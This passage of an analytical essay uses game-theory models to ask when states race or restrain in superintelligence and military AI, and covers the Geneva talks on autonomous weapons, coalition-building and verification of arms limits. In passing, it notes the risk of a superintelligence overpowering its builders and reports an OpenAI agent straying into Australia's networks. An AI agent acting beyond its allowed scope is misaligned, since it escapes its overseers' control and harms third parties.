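The algebra is right, but it compares leading only with following and omits the outcome in which neither state deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, a state that was sure its rival would not deploy would also hold back, since 0 is better than −12. States in the suicide region could therefore be in a stag hunt, racing because each expects the other to. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so each state must take its rival's acceleration as given. But this is an assumption about how rivals behave, which does not follow from the catastrophe being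 shared.

Tan makes a similar point by contrasting the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike normally survives, so the damage from a war counts against striking. The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between racing to AGI and holding back only because holding back gives no protection from it.

Tan suggests two remedies. States could promise the follower a share of the prize. In this example, the share would have to be about 42% to prevent deployment that leaves the two states worse off overall. Or an authority could make whoever deploys an unsafe system forfeit a large deposit, but rival states have no such authority over them.

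### When self-interest favours a halt

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find conditions under which a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a catastrophe can be any number of times as bad as a safe win is good. They assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a winner that paused has none. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, a joint pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is at least 8.9 times as bad, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

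A state can gain by pausing alone because the model's equations still give a state that pauses some chance of winning. It beats a racing rival 18% of the time, and those wins carry no risk of catastrophe, so pausing reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%. Racing would give the state a better chance of winning, and only a very severe catastrophe makes the added risk of 2.7 percentage points outweigh that. In Abraham and colleagues' model and Tan's basic model, pausing alone does not reduce the risk, so no catastrophe is severe enough to deter a state whose rival is racing.

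*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers a complete halt that is worth 0 to both sides. Racing alone is then worse than halting if the chance of catastrophe exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In the worked example, catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, but the threshold is only 25% because joint restraint is worth 50 instead of 0. The threshold falls further as the two states expect to gain more from peaceful progress.

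The post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom. Its author adds in a comment that if a loser's AI can also cause doom, holding back may be best whatever the rival does. In that case, each racer adds its own risk, as in the last row of the table.

### How bad it is to lose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from a premise shared by supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They argue that this premise makes racing reckless. Rivals might bomb data centres to stop the project. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt.

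In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. The worked example is also a stag hunt when the risks are 0.3 and 0.4, but a state should then hold back only if it sees more than a 67% chance that its rival will. We can therefore infer little about how reliable an agreement has to be from the fact that a race is a stag hunt.

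Katzke and Futerman also assume that being at a rival's mercy is as bad as extinction. In the worked example, this lowers the value of losing from 0 to −100. Joint restraint is still stable whenever *p* is above one quarter, because nobody loses if nobody races. But at risks of 0.3 and 0.4, the trust a state needs to hold back rises from 67% to 86%. If its rival is certain to race, no added risk short of certain catastrophe would deter the state from racing too, since holding back would mean certain defeat, which is as bad as catastrophe.

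A decisive advantage makes a race more dangerous but also makes it riskier to trust a rival. Katzke and Futerman expect that an agreement could work even if checks on it were far from perfect, because both sides would gain so much by keeping it. That holds only if being cheated would not be as disastrous as racing.

They give an example of the difficulty themselves, in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. To change its mind, an agreement would have to lower its estimate of the chance that China will build from 20% to below 10%.

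*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If both hold back, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would dominate. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one would be hard to keep, since rivals could steal the leading model, copy it by studying its answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres.

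They lower the payoff of a joint race to 1 to reflect its danger, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt only after they also lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, because of their doubts about domination, and raise the payoff of joint restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They use these numbers only to rank the outcomes. But a lone racer would also risk catastrophe, and in the worked example that risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so their case may be stronger than their tables suggest.

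In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause is easier to sustain when the loser's share is larger. If the loser gets 30% of what the winner gains, the pause becomes stable when a catastrophe is 0.8 times as bad as a win is good, half the earlier figure of 1.6.

### Who believes what about the risk

Governments act on the risk they perceive, so one that perceives a low risk can start a race that the other fears. Suppose state A thinks the risks are 0.3 and 0.4, while state B thinks they are 0.1 and 0.2. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects −30 from holding back and −10 from racing, so it races too.

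Both countries may be worried and still race. A holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too, so suspecting that B is a sceptic can be enough to make A race, much as a small doubt spreads in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risk alike, and they conclude that cooperation needs common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each government must know that the other sees it too.

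A government may also believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose each state in Tan's example thinks its own system is 80% likely to work and the other's only 70%. The expected loss is then 30 from following and 28 from leading (20 from catastrophe plus 8 for deployment), so each state would rather lead even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium" and sees it in the reasons that heads of AI companies give for competing.

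Tan infers that a serious accident would not slow a race and could speed it up, since each side would become more anxious to keep the technology out of the other's hands. In the worked example, however, an accident that raised the two states' estimates from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 would make joint restraint stable, provided each knew the other had raised its estimate.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly take the risk seriously and point to open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. The LessWrong post adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, and that Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a speech. These examples are better evidence of concern than of willingness to stop. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's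 slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Beliefs about whether the rival is racing matter just as much. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium cite the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, but a company's plan is weak evidence of what a government has decided. If Rendall and colleagues are right, it is too early to assume that China is racing, and an American attempt to reach superintelligence first could provoke China into racing.

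### Whether a leader can stop safely

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone can see how far ahead the leader is, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, while a lead of 1 or more allows full precautions. At these safety levels, the follower has nothing to gain by taking fewer precautions to catch up.

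Roussel and colleagues find a more worrying case, which they call "Subversion". Suppose one state has a lead that would let it win 88% of the time if both paused. The leader does better to pause, even if its rival races, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a win is good. But the follower does better to race against a pausing leader until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader still wins 62% of the time, so pausing remains worthwhile for it, but the danger now comes from the follower.

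A leader can take time for safety only while its lead lasts. If rivals can steal or copy its models, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, that time may be short.

### Which assumptions fit battlefield AI

Most of these models end when one side finishes first, but battlefield AI has no finish line. Russia and Ukraine have matched each other's drone designs, and neither has won the war as a result. A side that falls behind loses soldiers and ground, then tries to catch up. The assumption that the winner takes all therefore applies only to far more capable systems, if at all. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that when capability improves gradually, rivals can keep pace and nobody gains a decisive advantage.

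The trade-off between safety and speed already applies. An army that stops checking each target strikes faster but makes more mistakes, and a close rival makes it more tempting to skip the checks. But civilians bear much of the harm from these mistakes, so that harm may hardly affect the army's choice. For drones, the formula used by Catalini and colleagues fits better than a model of shared catastrophe.

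Tan lists autonomous weapons among the races in which a shared catastrophe might fail to deter. That would be true if one side's weapons could ruin both sides no matter what the other deployed. But Scharre worried that two automated forces could react to each other too fast for anyone to stop them. A state that kept its own forces under human control would remove part of that danger, so the size of the catastrophe would still affect its decision about whether to automate.

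Nuclear decision support fits the shared-risk models best, and the danger there does not depend on superintelligence. Suppose each side's automated warning system has an independent 1% chance of starting a war by mistake. One system creates a 1% risk and two create a 1.99% risk, so the second adds almost as much as the first. With the prizes in the worked example, a state would refuse to automate, even against a rival that had done so, if nuclear war were about fifty times as bad as winning was good. That ratio is easy to believe when the prize is only a somewhat faster decision. By contrast, if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could ruin everyone, a second project might add little risk, which would give a state less reason to hold back alone.

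A government that fears losing its weapons before it can fire them may think it has more to gain from automation. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think such automation could appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

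## What an agreement on military AI would limit, and who must join

An army that fears falling behind in drones needs a different agreement from a government that fears an accidental nuclear launch. The table lists four problems and the kind of limit that addresses each.

| Problem | Limit | Example in military AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One side's lead is the other's shortfall** | A ratio, or parity | Equal numbers of attack drones | Better software shifts the balance without changing the count |
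| **Everyone draws on one stock** | A total cap, divided into national shares | A quota of very large AI training runs | Each share is also a military asset |
| **An accident could harm both sides** | Rules of conduct and testing standards | A person must approve any nuclear launch | Militaries can obey the wording and ignore the purpose |
| **Each side arms because it fears the other** | Hotlines and notification | A warning before an exercise with autonomous aircraft | The rival may not answer, or may not believe the message |

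### Ratios and shares

The Washington ratio worked partly because a ton of American battleship had roughly the same military value as a ton of Japanese battleship. Drones are harder to compare. Suppose two states agree to keep 1,000 attack drones each, and each has 200 pilots who fly one drone at a time. If one state then installs software that lets its drones fly themselves, it can send all 1,000 at once without breaking the agreement, while the other can still send only 200. The limit would therefore have to cover software too. But a state can copy new software onto a whole fleet far faster than it can build a ship, so the other side would have little warning if it broke the limit.

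The two sides also need a ratio that both can accept. Ukraine wants several times as many long-range drones as Russia has, and Russia is unlikely to agree to that. Agreement might require a concession like the one Japan received over Pacific bases, such as keeping long-range drones away from a shared border.

National shares worked for halibut because one owner's catch did not threaten another owner. Little in military AI resembles a stock of fish. The closest case is the danger from training very powerful models, if each attempt endangers everyone. Suppose each very large training run has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten runs a year then carry a 9.6% risk and four carry a 3.9% risk, whoever does the training. Governments could cap the total at four a year, and dividing or trading those runs among themselves would not change the shared risk.

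But a country that bought all four would also get all the most capable models. States would compete over how to divide the cap even though it addresses a shared risk, so negotiators would still have to settle a ratio. If shares were based on past use, states would rush to train models beforehand, as in the halibut fishery. Better training methods could also let a state build a dangerous model with a run too small to count against the quota.

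### Rules of conduct and testing

Rules of conduct restrict how militaries use their forces but do not limit the size of those forces. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed similar rules for autonomous weapons. These would ban weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and weapons that target people. They would also restrict the kinds of target that other autonomous weapons may attack, and the area and length of time in which those weapons may operate.

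A rule requiring human approval of strikes fails if an army can comply without properly checking its targets. At the rate of strikes Ferguson gives for Ukraine, two officers spending ten seconds on each target could approve nearly all of them, but would have almost no chance of noticing a mistake. The rule therefore has to specify what the person approving a strike must know and how long they must have to decide. Stricter requirements slow an army down more, and an army that relies on speed will resist them.

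Testing standards are hard to meet when failures must be rare, because showing that they are rare takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an army needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, since a system that failed exactly that often would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, the army needs about three million. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers did not consider.

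Many governments already have a legal duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) cites that duty in objecting to a draft text that described safeguards as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. It argues that this wording would give the safeguards less weight than the rest of the text. Rivals have some reason to want each other to test well, at least for warning systems, because a false alarm on one side could destroy both.

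### Hotlines and notification

Two governments that arm only out of fear may not need a limit on weapons if they can reassure each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, because their messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships. With AI, a government could warn a rival before an exercise with autonomous aircraft. It could also report at once that one of its software agents had strayed into the rival's networks, as an OpenAI agent strayed into Australia's.

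A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that had attacked on purpose could also use the line to claim an accident, so the other side has little reason to believe such a message without evidence. Two automated forces might finish an exchange of fire before anyone could call. If the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't change either side's choice, because each does better by arming whatever the other does.

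### When one party stays outside

If there are three parties, two can agree on a limit without the third, but the effects differ between a pasture and an arms race.

Suppose three herders share the pasture on which each animal earns 12 minus the total number of animals. In equilibrium, each herder grazes three animals and earns 9. Two of them agree to cut to two animals each. If the third kept three, there would be seven animals earning 5 each, and the pair would earn 10 apiece. But the third herder's best response to the pair's four animals is to graze four. With eight animals, each animal earns 4, so the pair earn 8 apiece and the outsider earns 16.

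A different joint cut would not help. If the pair graze *P* animals in total and the third herder responds, the pair earn *P*(12 − *P*)/2. This is highest when *P* is six, the number they started with.

Suppose there are three states, and each compares its own arms with the average of the other two. Each has a payoff of 6(own arms − average of the others' arms) − (own arms)²/2. As in the two-state example, each builds six units and gets −18. If two of them choose their arms jointly, they take into account that each unit one of them builds lowers the other's payoff by 3. A unit is therefore worth 3 to the pair instead of 6, and each stops at three units. Each member of the pair then faces an average of 4.5 units. It loses 9 from being 1.5 units behind and 4.5 from building its own arms, for a total of −13.5. The outsider still builds six units. It gains 18 from being three units ahead and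 loses 18 from building its own arms, for a total of 0.

| | Each of the pair | The third party |
|---|---|---|
| **Pasture, no limit** | 9 | 9 |
| **Pasture, two cut from 3 animals to 2** | 8 | 16 |
| **Pasture, all three cut to 2** | 12 | 12 |
| **Arms, no limit** | −18 | −18 |
| **Arms, two cut from 6 units to 3** | −13.5 | 0 |
| **Arms, all three cut to 3** | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The outsider benefits from the other two's restraint in both cases, but only the herder expands in response. Their restraint leaves more grass, which makes a fourth animal worth adding. A seventh unit of arms would still cost the third state 6.5 and bring in 6, however few arms the others have, so it stays at six.

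The two states also gain only because they threaten each other. If they were allies who compared themselves only with the outsider, cutting to three units would lower each one's payoff from −18 to −22.5.

The model omits the possibility that falling behind the outsider is fatal. Each unit of shortfall lowers a state's payoff by the same 6, but a state with three units facing one with six might be conquered. The agreement raises each member's payoff by 4.5, so if defeat would lower it by a further 100, an extra 4.5% risk of defeat would cancel the gain. The two members could promise to defend each other, since together they match the outsider's six units. Or they could cut less, to five units each. Each member's payoff would still rise, to −15.5, and the outsider would have 1.2 times as many arms as either of them, less than the 1.5 times that an attacker needed in one version of Fearon's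 model.

European governments have faced this problem with landmines. More than 160 states joined a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

### Zagare's three-state race

In *Multilateral Arms Races* (2021), the political scientist Frank Zagare studied when such partial agreements can grow. In his model, three states each choose between arming and holding back. A state that holds back loses 1 and creates benefits of 2, such as lower tension, which all three states share equally. If all three hold back, each gets 1. If two do, they get 1/3 each and the third gets 4/3. A state that holds back alone gets −1/3, while the other two get 2/3 each. If nobody holds back, they all get 0.

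These are the payoffs of the arms example on a different scale. Multiplying each by 13.5 and subtracting 18 gives the last three rows of the table.

If there are *n* states, and each state's restraint brings total benefits, shared equally among them, of *r* times what it gives up, then *m* states that hold back together each have a net gain of *rm*/*n* − 1 times what they give up. This is positive only if *m* is greater than *n*/*r*. With three states and an *r* of 2, two are enough. If *r* were 1.4, two would lose by holding back without the third. With ten states and an *r* of 2, it would take six.

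Even when two states gain together, either could raise its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by cheating. Zagare suggests that a shock, such as a new common threat, might still hold them together for a while. If it does, they can offer the outsider a share of the gains to join. If all three show restraint, their payoffs total 3. The pair could give the outsider 5/3, which is more than the 4/3 it gets by arming, and keep 2/3 each, twice what they had before. The political scientist Norman Schofield had shown that a coalition of this kind can keep growing until it includes everyone.

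Zagare finds the same pattern in the naval talks between the wars. In 1921 the United States and Britain quickly agreed on the American plan and then won Japan over with concessions. Besides the promise about bases, Japan got to keep its new battleship *Mutsu* and scrap an older, smaller one instead. In 1927 the Americans and the British could not agree on what parity in cruisers meant, so there was no coalition for Japan to join. They settled that dispute before the London conference of 1930, and Japan again received concessions.

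The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how an outsider can undo an agreement. It bound the United States and Russia but not China, which built up such missiles. The United States left in August 2019. American officials blamed Russian violations, but Zagare thinks the main strategic target was China. The three-state model fits this case poorly. Its outsider can only arm or hold back, so it cannot keep building while the others are bound.

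Two of the herders would lose by cutting first, but they can make their cuts depend on the third herder's joining. If refusal means that everyone goes on as before, the third herder gets 9 by refusing and 12 by joining. If the pair had already cut, the third would be earning 16 and would want at least 4 in compensation for joining. Two states can gain by starting alone, but they lose some of this leverage, because the third state then gets 0 by staying out and −4.5 by joining.

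If states agree to limit themselves only once others join, a single holdout can block the whole agreement. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some of them never have.

How many parties must join an agreement on military AI depends on what the AI is used for. If all nine nuclear-armed states automated their warning systems, and each system again carried a 1% risk of starting a war by mistake, the combined risk would be 8.6%. If two of the nine kept people in charge, it would fall to 6.8%, and the other seven would have no new reason to automate. Two governments could therefore reduce the risk without waiting for the rest. A limit on cheap attack drones would need neighbouring states to join too, because an army that gave up the drones would leave its soldiers exposed to every neighbour that still used them. Armed groups would never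 sign such an agreement.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. In November 2013 the parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Informal meetings began the next year, and a group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons. In 2023 they asked the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025).

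The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said the agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, require human judgement and control, set out ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and cover responsibility for its use.

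The elements are rules of conduct and testing standards. The chair mentioned no cap on numbers or ratio, so they address accidents and harm to civilians but leave rivals free to compete. That makes agreement among 128 governments more likely, although some supporters hope for more. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) links the spread of these weapons to an arms race. Rules on how armies use them could make the race less harmful but would probably not slow it much.

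The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, some governments have prevented debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by keeping observers out. The United Nations transcript of the September 2026 opening session shows that Russia accepted the rules only on condition that non-governmental organisations made no accusations against member states.

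The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. On 21 November, the parties gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. The parties will decide later whether it should be legally binding, according to the legal news service Jurist.

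*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement by Switzerland, which chaired the conference, calling the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views have merit, because the experts have moved from listing possible elements of an instrument to drafting one, but the parties postponed the question that divided them most.

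### What the governments want

The United States has long preferred voluntary principles. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". According to the outlet, the worry was that a treaty would hold back the countries that complied with it, even from uses that could save lives. The United States instead offered non-binding principles drawn from Pentagon policy. Jurist reports that it took a similar position at the November 2026 conference.

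The American argument is a version of the outsider problem in which a state joins the treaty and then cheats. It is a good argument against a treaty that caps what weapons can do, since a state that complied could fall dangerously far behind. It is weaker against rules that the United States already follows. Pentagon policy requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A treaty with the same requirement would leave the United States little worse off, even if a rival cheated.

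Russia told the September meeting that existing law was sufficient and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also said that autonomous weapons had large advantages and could reduce the harm that the laws of war exist to prevent. Russia accepts that people should control these weapons but would let each state decide how, so the rule would not constrain anyone. If Russia means what it says, its preferences look like Deadlock, in which a government would rather race than have both sides hold back. Its war in Ukraine gives it an obvious reason to prefer racing now. But a government holding out for a concession might say the same things.

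In a brief statement in September, China welcomed the experts' report, supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate". In a 2018 paper, China had defined the weapons at issue narrowly. They would have to be lethal, operate without any human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn in ways that people did not expect. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban based on this definition would restrict China very little and would not affect most of the drones now in use.

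Austria wants a treaty, and led the push for a binding protocol with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Its delegate said that a few governments had forced through deletions and major changes at the last minute, and that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining issues. Britain took a middle position, asking for a new mandate that could "command broad support".

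Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. Many states would support them. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single government can block its decisions. Russia says that discussing the issue in another forum would be counterproductive, but it has an interest in keeping the talks in the convention, where it has a veto.

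A treaty might not hold even if a large majority of states support it. Zagare cites the political scientist Russell Hardin, who found that in a prisoner's dilemma with three or more players, most players would vote for universal restraint over any other outcome, but each would still gain by arming after the vote. Many of the 163 states are also not rivals of one another, so their joint restraint would remove few of the threats that make states arm. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China could still protect civilians in wars that its members fight and might make other governments more reluctant to use the banned weapons.

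### Voluntary rules and nuclear weapons

Governments have also struggled to agree on voluntary rules. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. China endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague, but not the one from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did.

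The document was not binding, so the refusals to endorse it are a bad sign for a treaty with firmer rules. But governments sometimes reject a text because of who proposed it or how it is worded, so the refusals are not conclusive.

The United States and China have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Each country became a little safer if the other meant it, and neither lost any military strength. They did not need Russia to join, because an automated launch system would be no more useful to Russia if the United States and China did without one.

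The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the software that interprets radar signals or advises a president, and a false warning from that software could lead a person to order a launch. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised to keep people involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. If China accepted the same wording, its promise would also cover warning systems.

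## Verification: proving compliance without exposing secrets

A fisheries officer can weigh a boat's halibut without learning anything that would help someone attack the boat, though its owner may want to keep a good fishing ground secret. But an inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where they are, how soldiers guard them and perhaps what else the base contains, all of which would help an enemy destroy them. Khrushchev had a similar worry when he resisted letting inspectors check more than a few Soviet tremors a year for signs of nuclear tests.

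*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this conflict between proof and secrecy the transparency–security trade-off and argues that it is the main reason rivals seldom limit their arms. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why limits are rare, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can allow inspections.

### A deal without inspectors

In the model, two states bargain repeatedly over what they dispute. State B might arm in secret, and state A tries to find out. (Similar results hold if both can arm.) In each period, A either starts a costly conflict (a war or an arms race) or offers B a share of what they dispute. If B accepts, it then decides whether to spend money on secret arming. Under a deal, A offers B a larger share than it otherwise would, and stops doing so if it catches B arming.

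B will keep to a deal without inspections if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with the present one.
- λ is the probability that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the probability that A detects a period of arming that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, or what the two states save between them by avoiding conflict and the cost of arming.
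- k is what one period of arming costs B.
- W is what B would get from a conflict once it had armed.
- V is what B would get if the deal collapsed before it had armed.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected benefit of arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is what B risks losing. A can offer B at most the whole surplus, and B loses that surplus if A finds out about the arming, either by detecting it or because it succeeds.

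Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 0.1, S is 1 and W − V is 3. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.54, or 0.44, and the expected loss is 0.18 + 0.72τ. B complies if τ is at least 0.26/0.72, so A must have at least about a 36% chance of detecting B's arming in each period.

If arming has a 30% chance of success instead of 20%, A needs a 70% chance of detecting it. If arming would gain B only 2 instead of 3, an 11% chance of detection is enough. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the military balance less than they would under a ban.

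If arming has a 40% chance of success, even certain detection would not deter B, because the temptation is 0.98 and B can lose at most 0.9. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that a period is short enough for little arming to happen in it. This assumption fits battleships better than software, which an army can copy quickly. They also assume that successful arming becomes known immediately, because B will want to use its new strength in bargaining, but an army might prefer to hide new software until a war.

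### When access tempts the inspecting side

If A's spies and satellites are not good enough, B can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if the inspectors learned nothing except whether B was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible. But inspectors may also learn things that would help A in a conflict. Let *U* be what A would get from a conflict while B is open to inspection. A deal then has to meet a further condition:

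1 + δU − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the total value of everything in dispute, now and in the future, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The 1 on the left is the present period's share of that total. The rest of the left-hand side is what the two states could get by breaking the deal. A could exploit what its inspectors had learned, and B could expel them and arm. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the total can satisfy both states.

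Suppose that without inspections a conflict would be worth 7 to A and 2 to B, or 5 to B once B had armed. As in the earlier example, S is 1 and W − V is 3. The left-hand side is then 3.24 + 0.9*U*, so *U* can be at most about 7.5. Inspections can therefore raise the value of a conflict to A by about 0.5 before the deal fails.

Now suppose that A's own intelligence gives it a 20% chance of detecting arming, and that inspections can raise this. If each extra 10 percentage points also shifts 0.1 of the value of a conflict from B to A, a deal is possible when the chance of detection is between about 41% and 71%. The minimum is higher than 36% because A now needs a larger share to keep it from attacking, which leaves less to reward B. If each extra 10 points shifts 0.2 instead, no level of access works, because A needs at least a 52% chance of detection to deter cheating, but anything above 46%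 gives A too much to gain from a conflict.

In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman add that state B would keep inspectors out even if everyone knew it was arming, because letting them in would weaken it in a conflict. Refusing inspections is therefore poor evidence that a state has forbidden weapons.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

American officials treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that it was hiding weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the obstructed visits were to sensitive places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam from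 assassins. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime.

The evidence does not establish Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that there would have been no war without the trade-off. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had another reason to protect the people and offices involved. An American government that wanted Saddam gone for other reasons might have invaded regardless of what the inspectors found.

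Between the world wars, governments limited capital ships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but one that small would make little difference in battle. In the model's terms, λ was low and τ was high.

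Armies and air forces were harder to watch. A country with conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have worked. Allied supervisors had monitored both in Germany after its defeat, and British and French officials thought they had succeeded. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain also worried that if France saw how weak Britain was, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

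Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers from space. The missiles had also become easier to recognise, because the superpowers had moved many of them into silos, while civilian rockets still took off from open launch pads.

Satellites could not track the smaller, mobile missiles that the superpowers agreed to eliminate in 1987. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. In later talks, the United States proposed access to just one production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing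 the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. But relations between the two countries were also improving, so it is hard to say how much the new procedures achieved by themselves.

The rivalries in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes them important, but we cannot infer from this share how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Domestic politics and the desire for an advantage also shaped the naval and missile treaties.

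### Hard to recognise, and used everywhere

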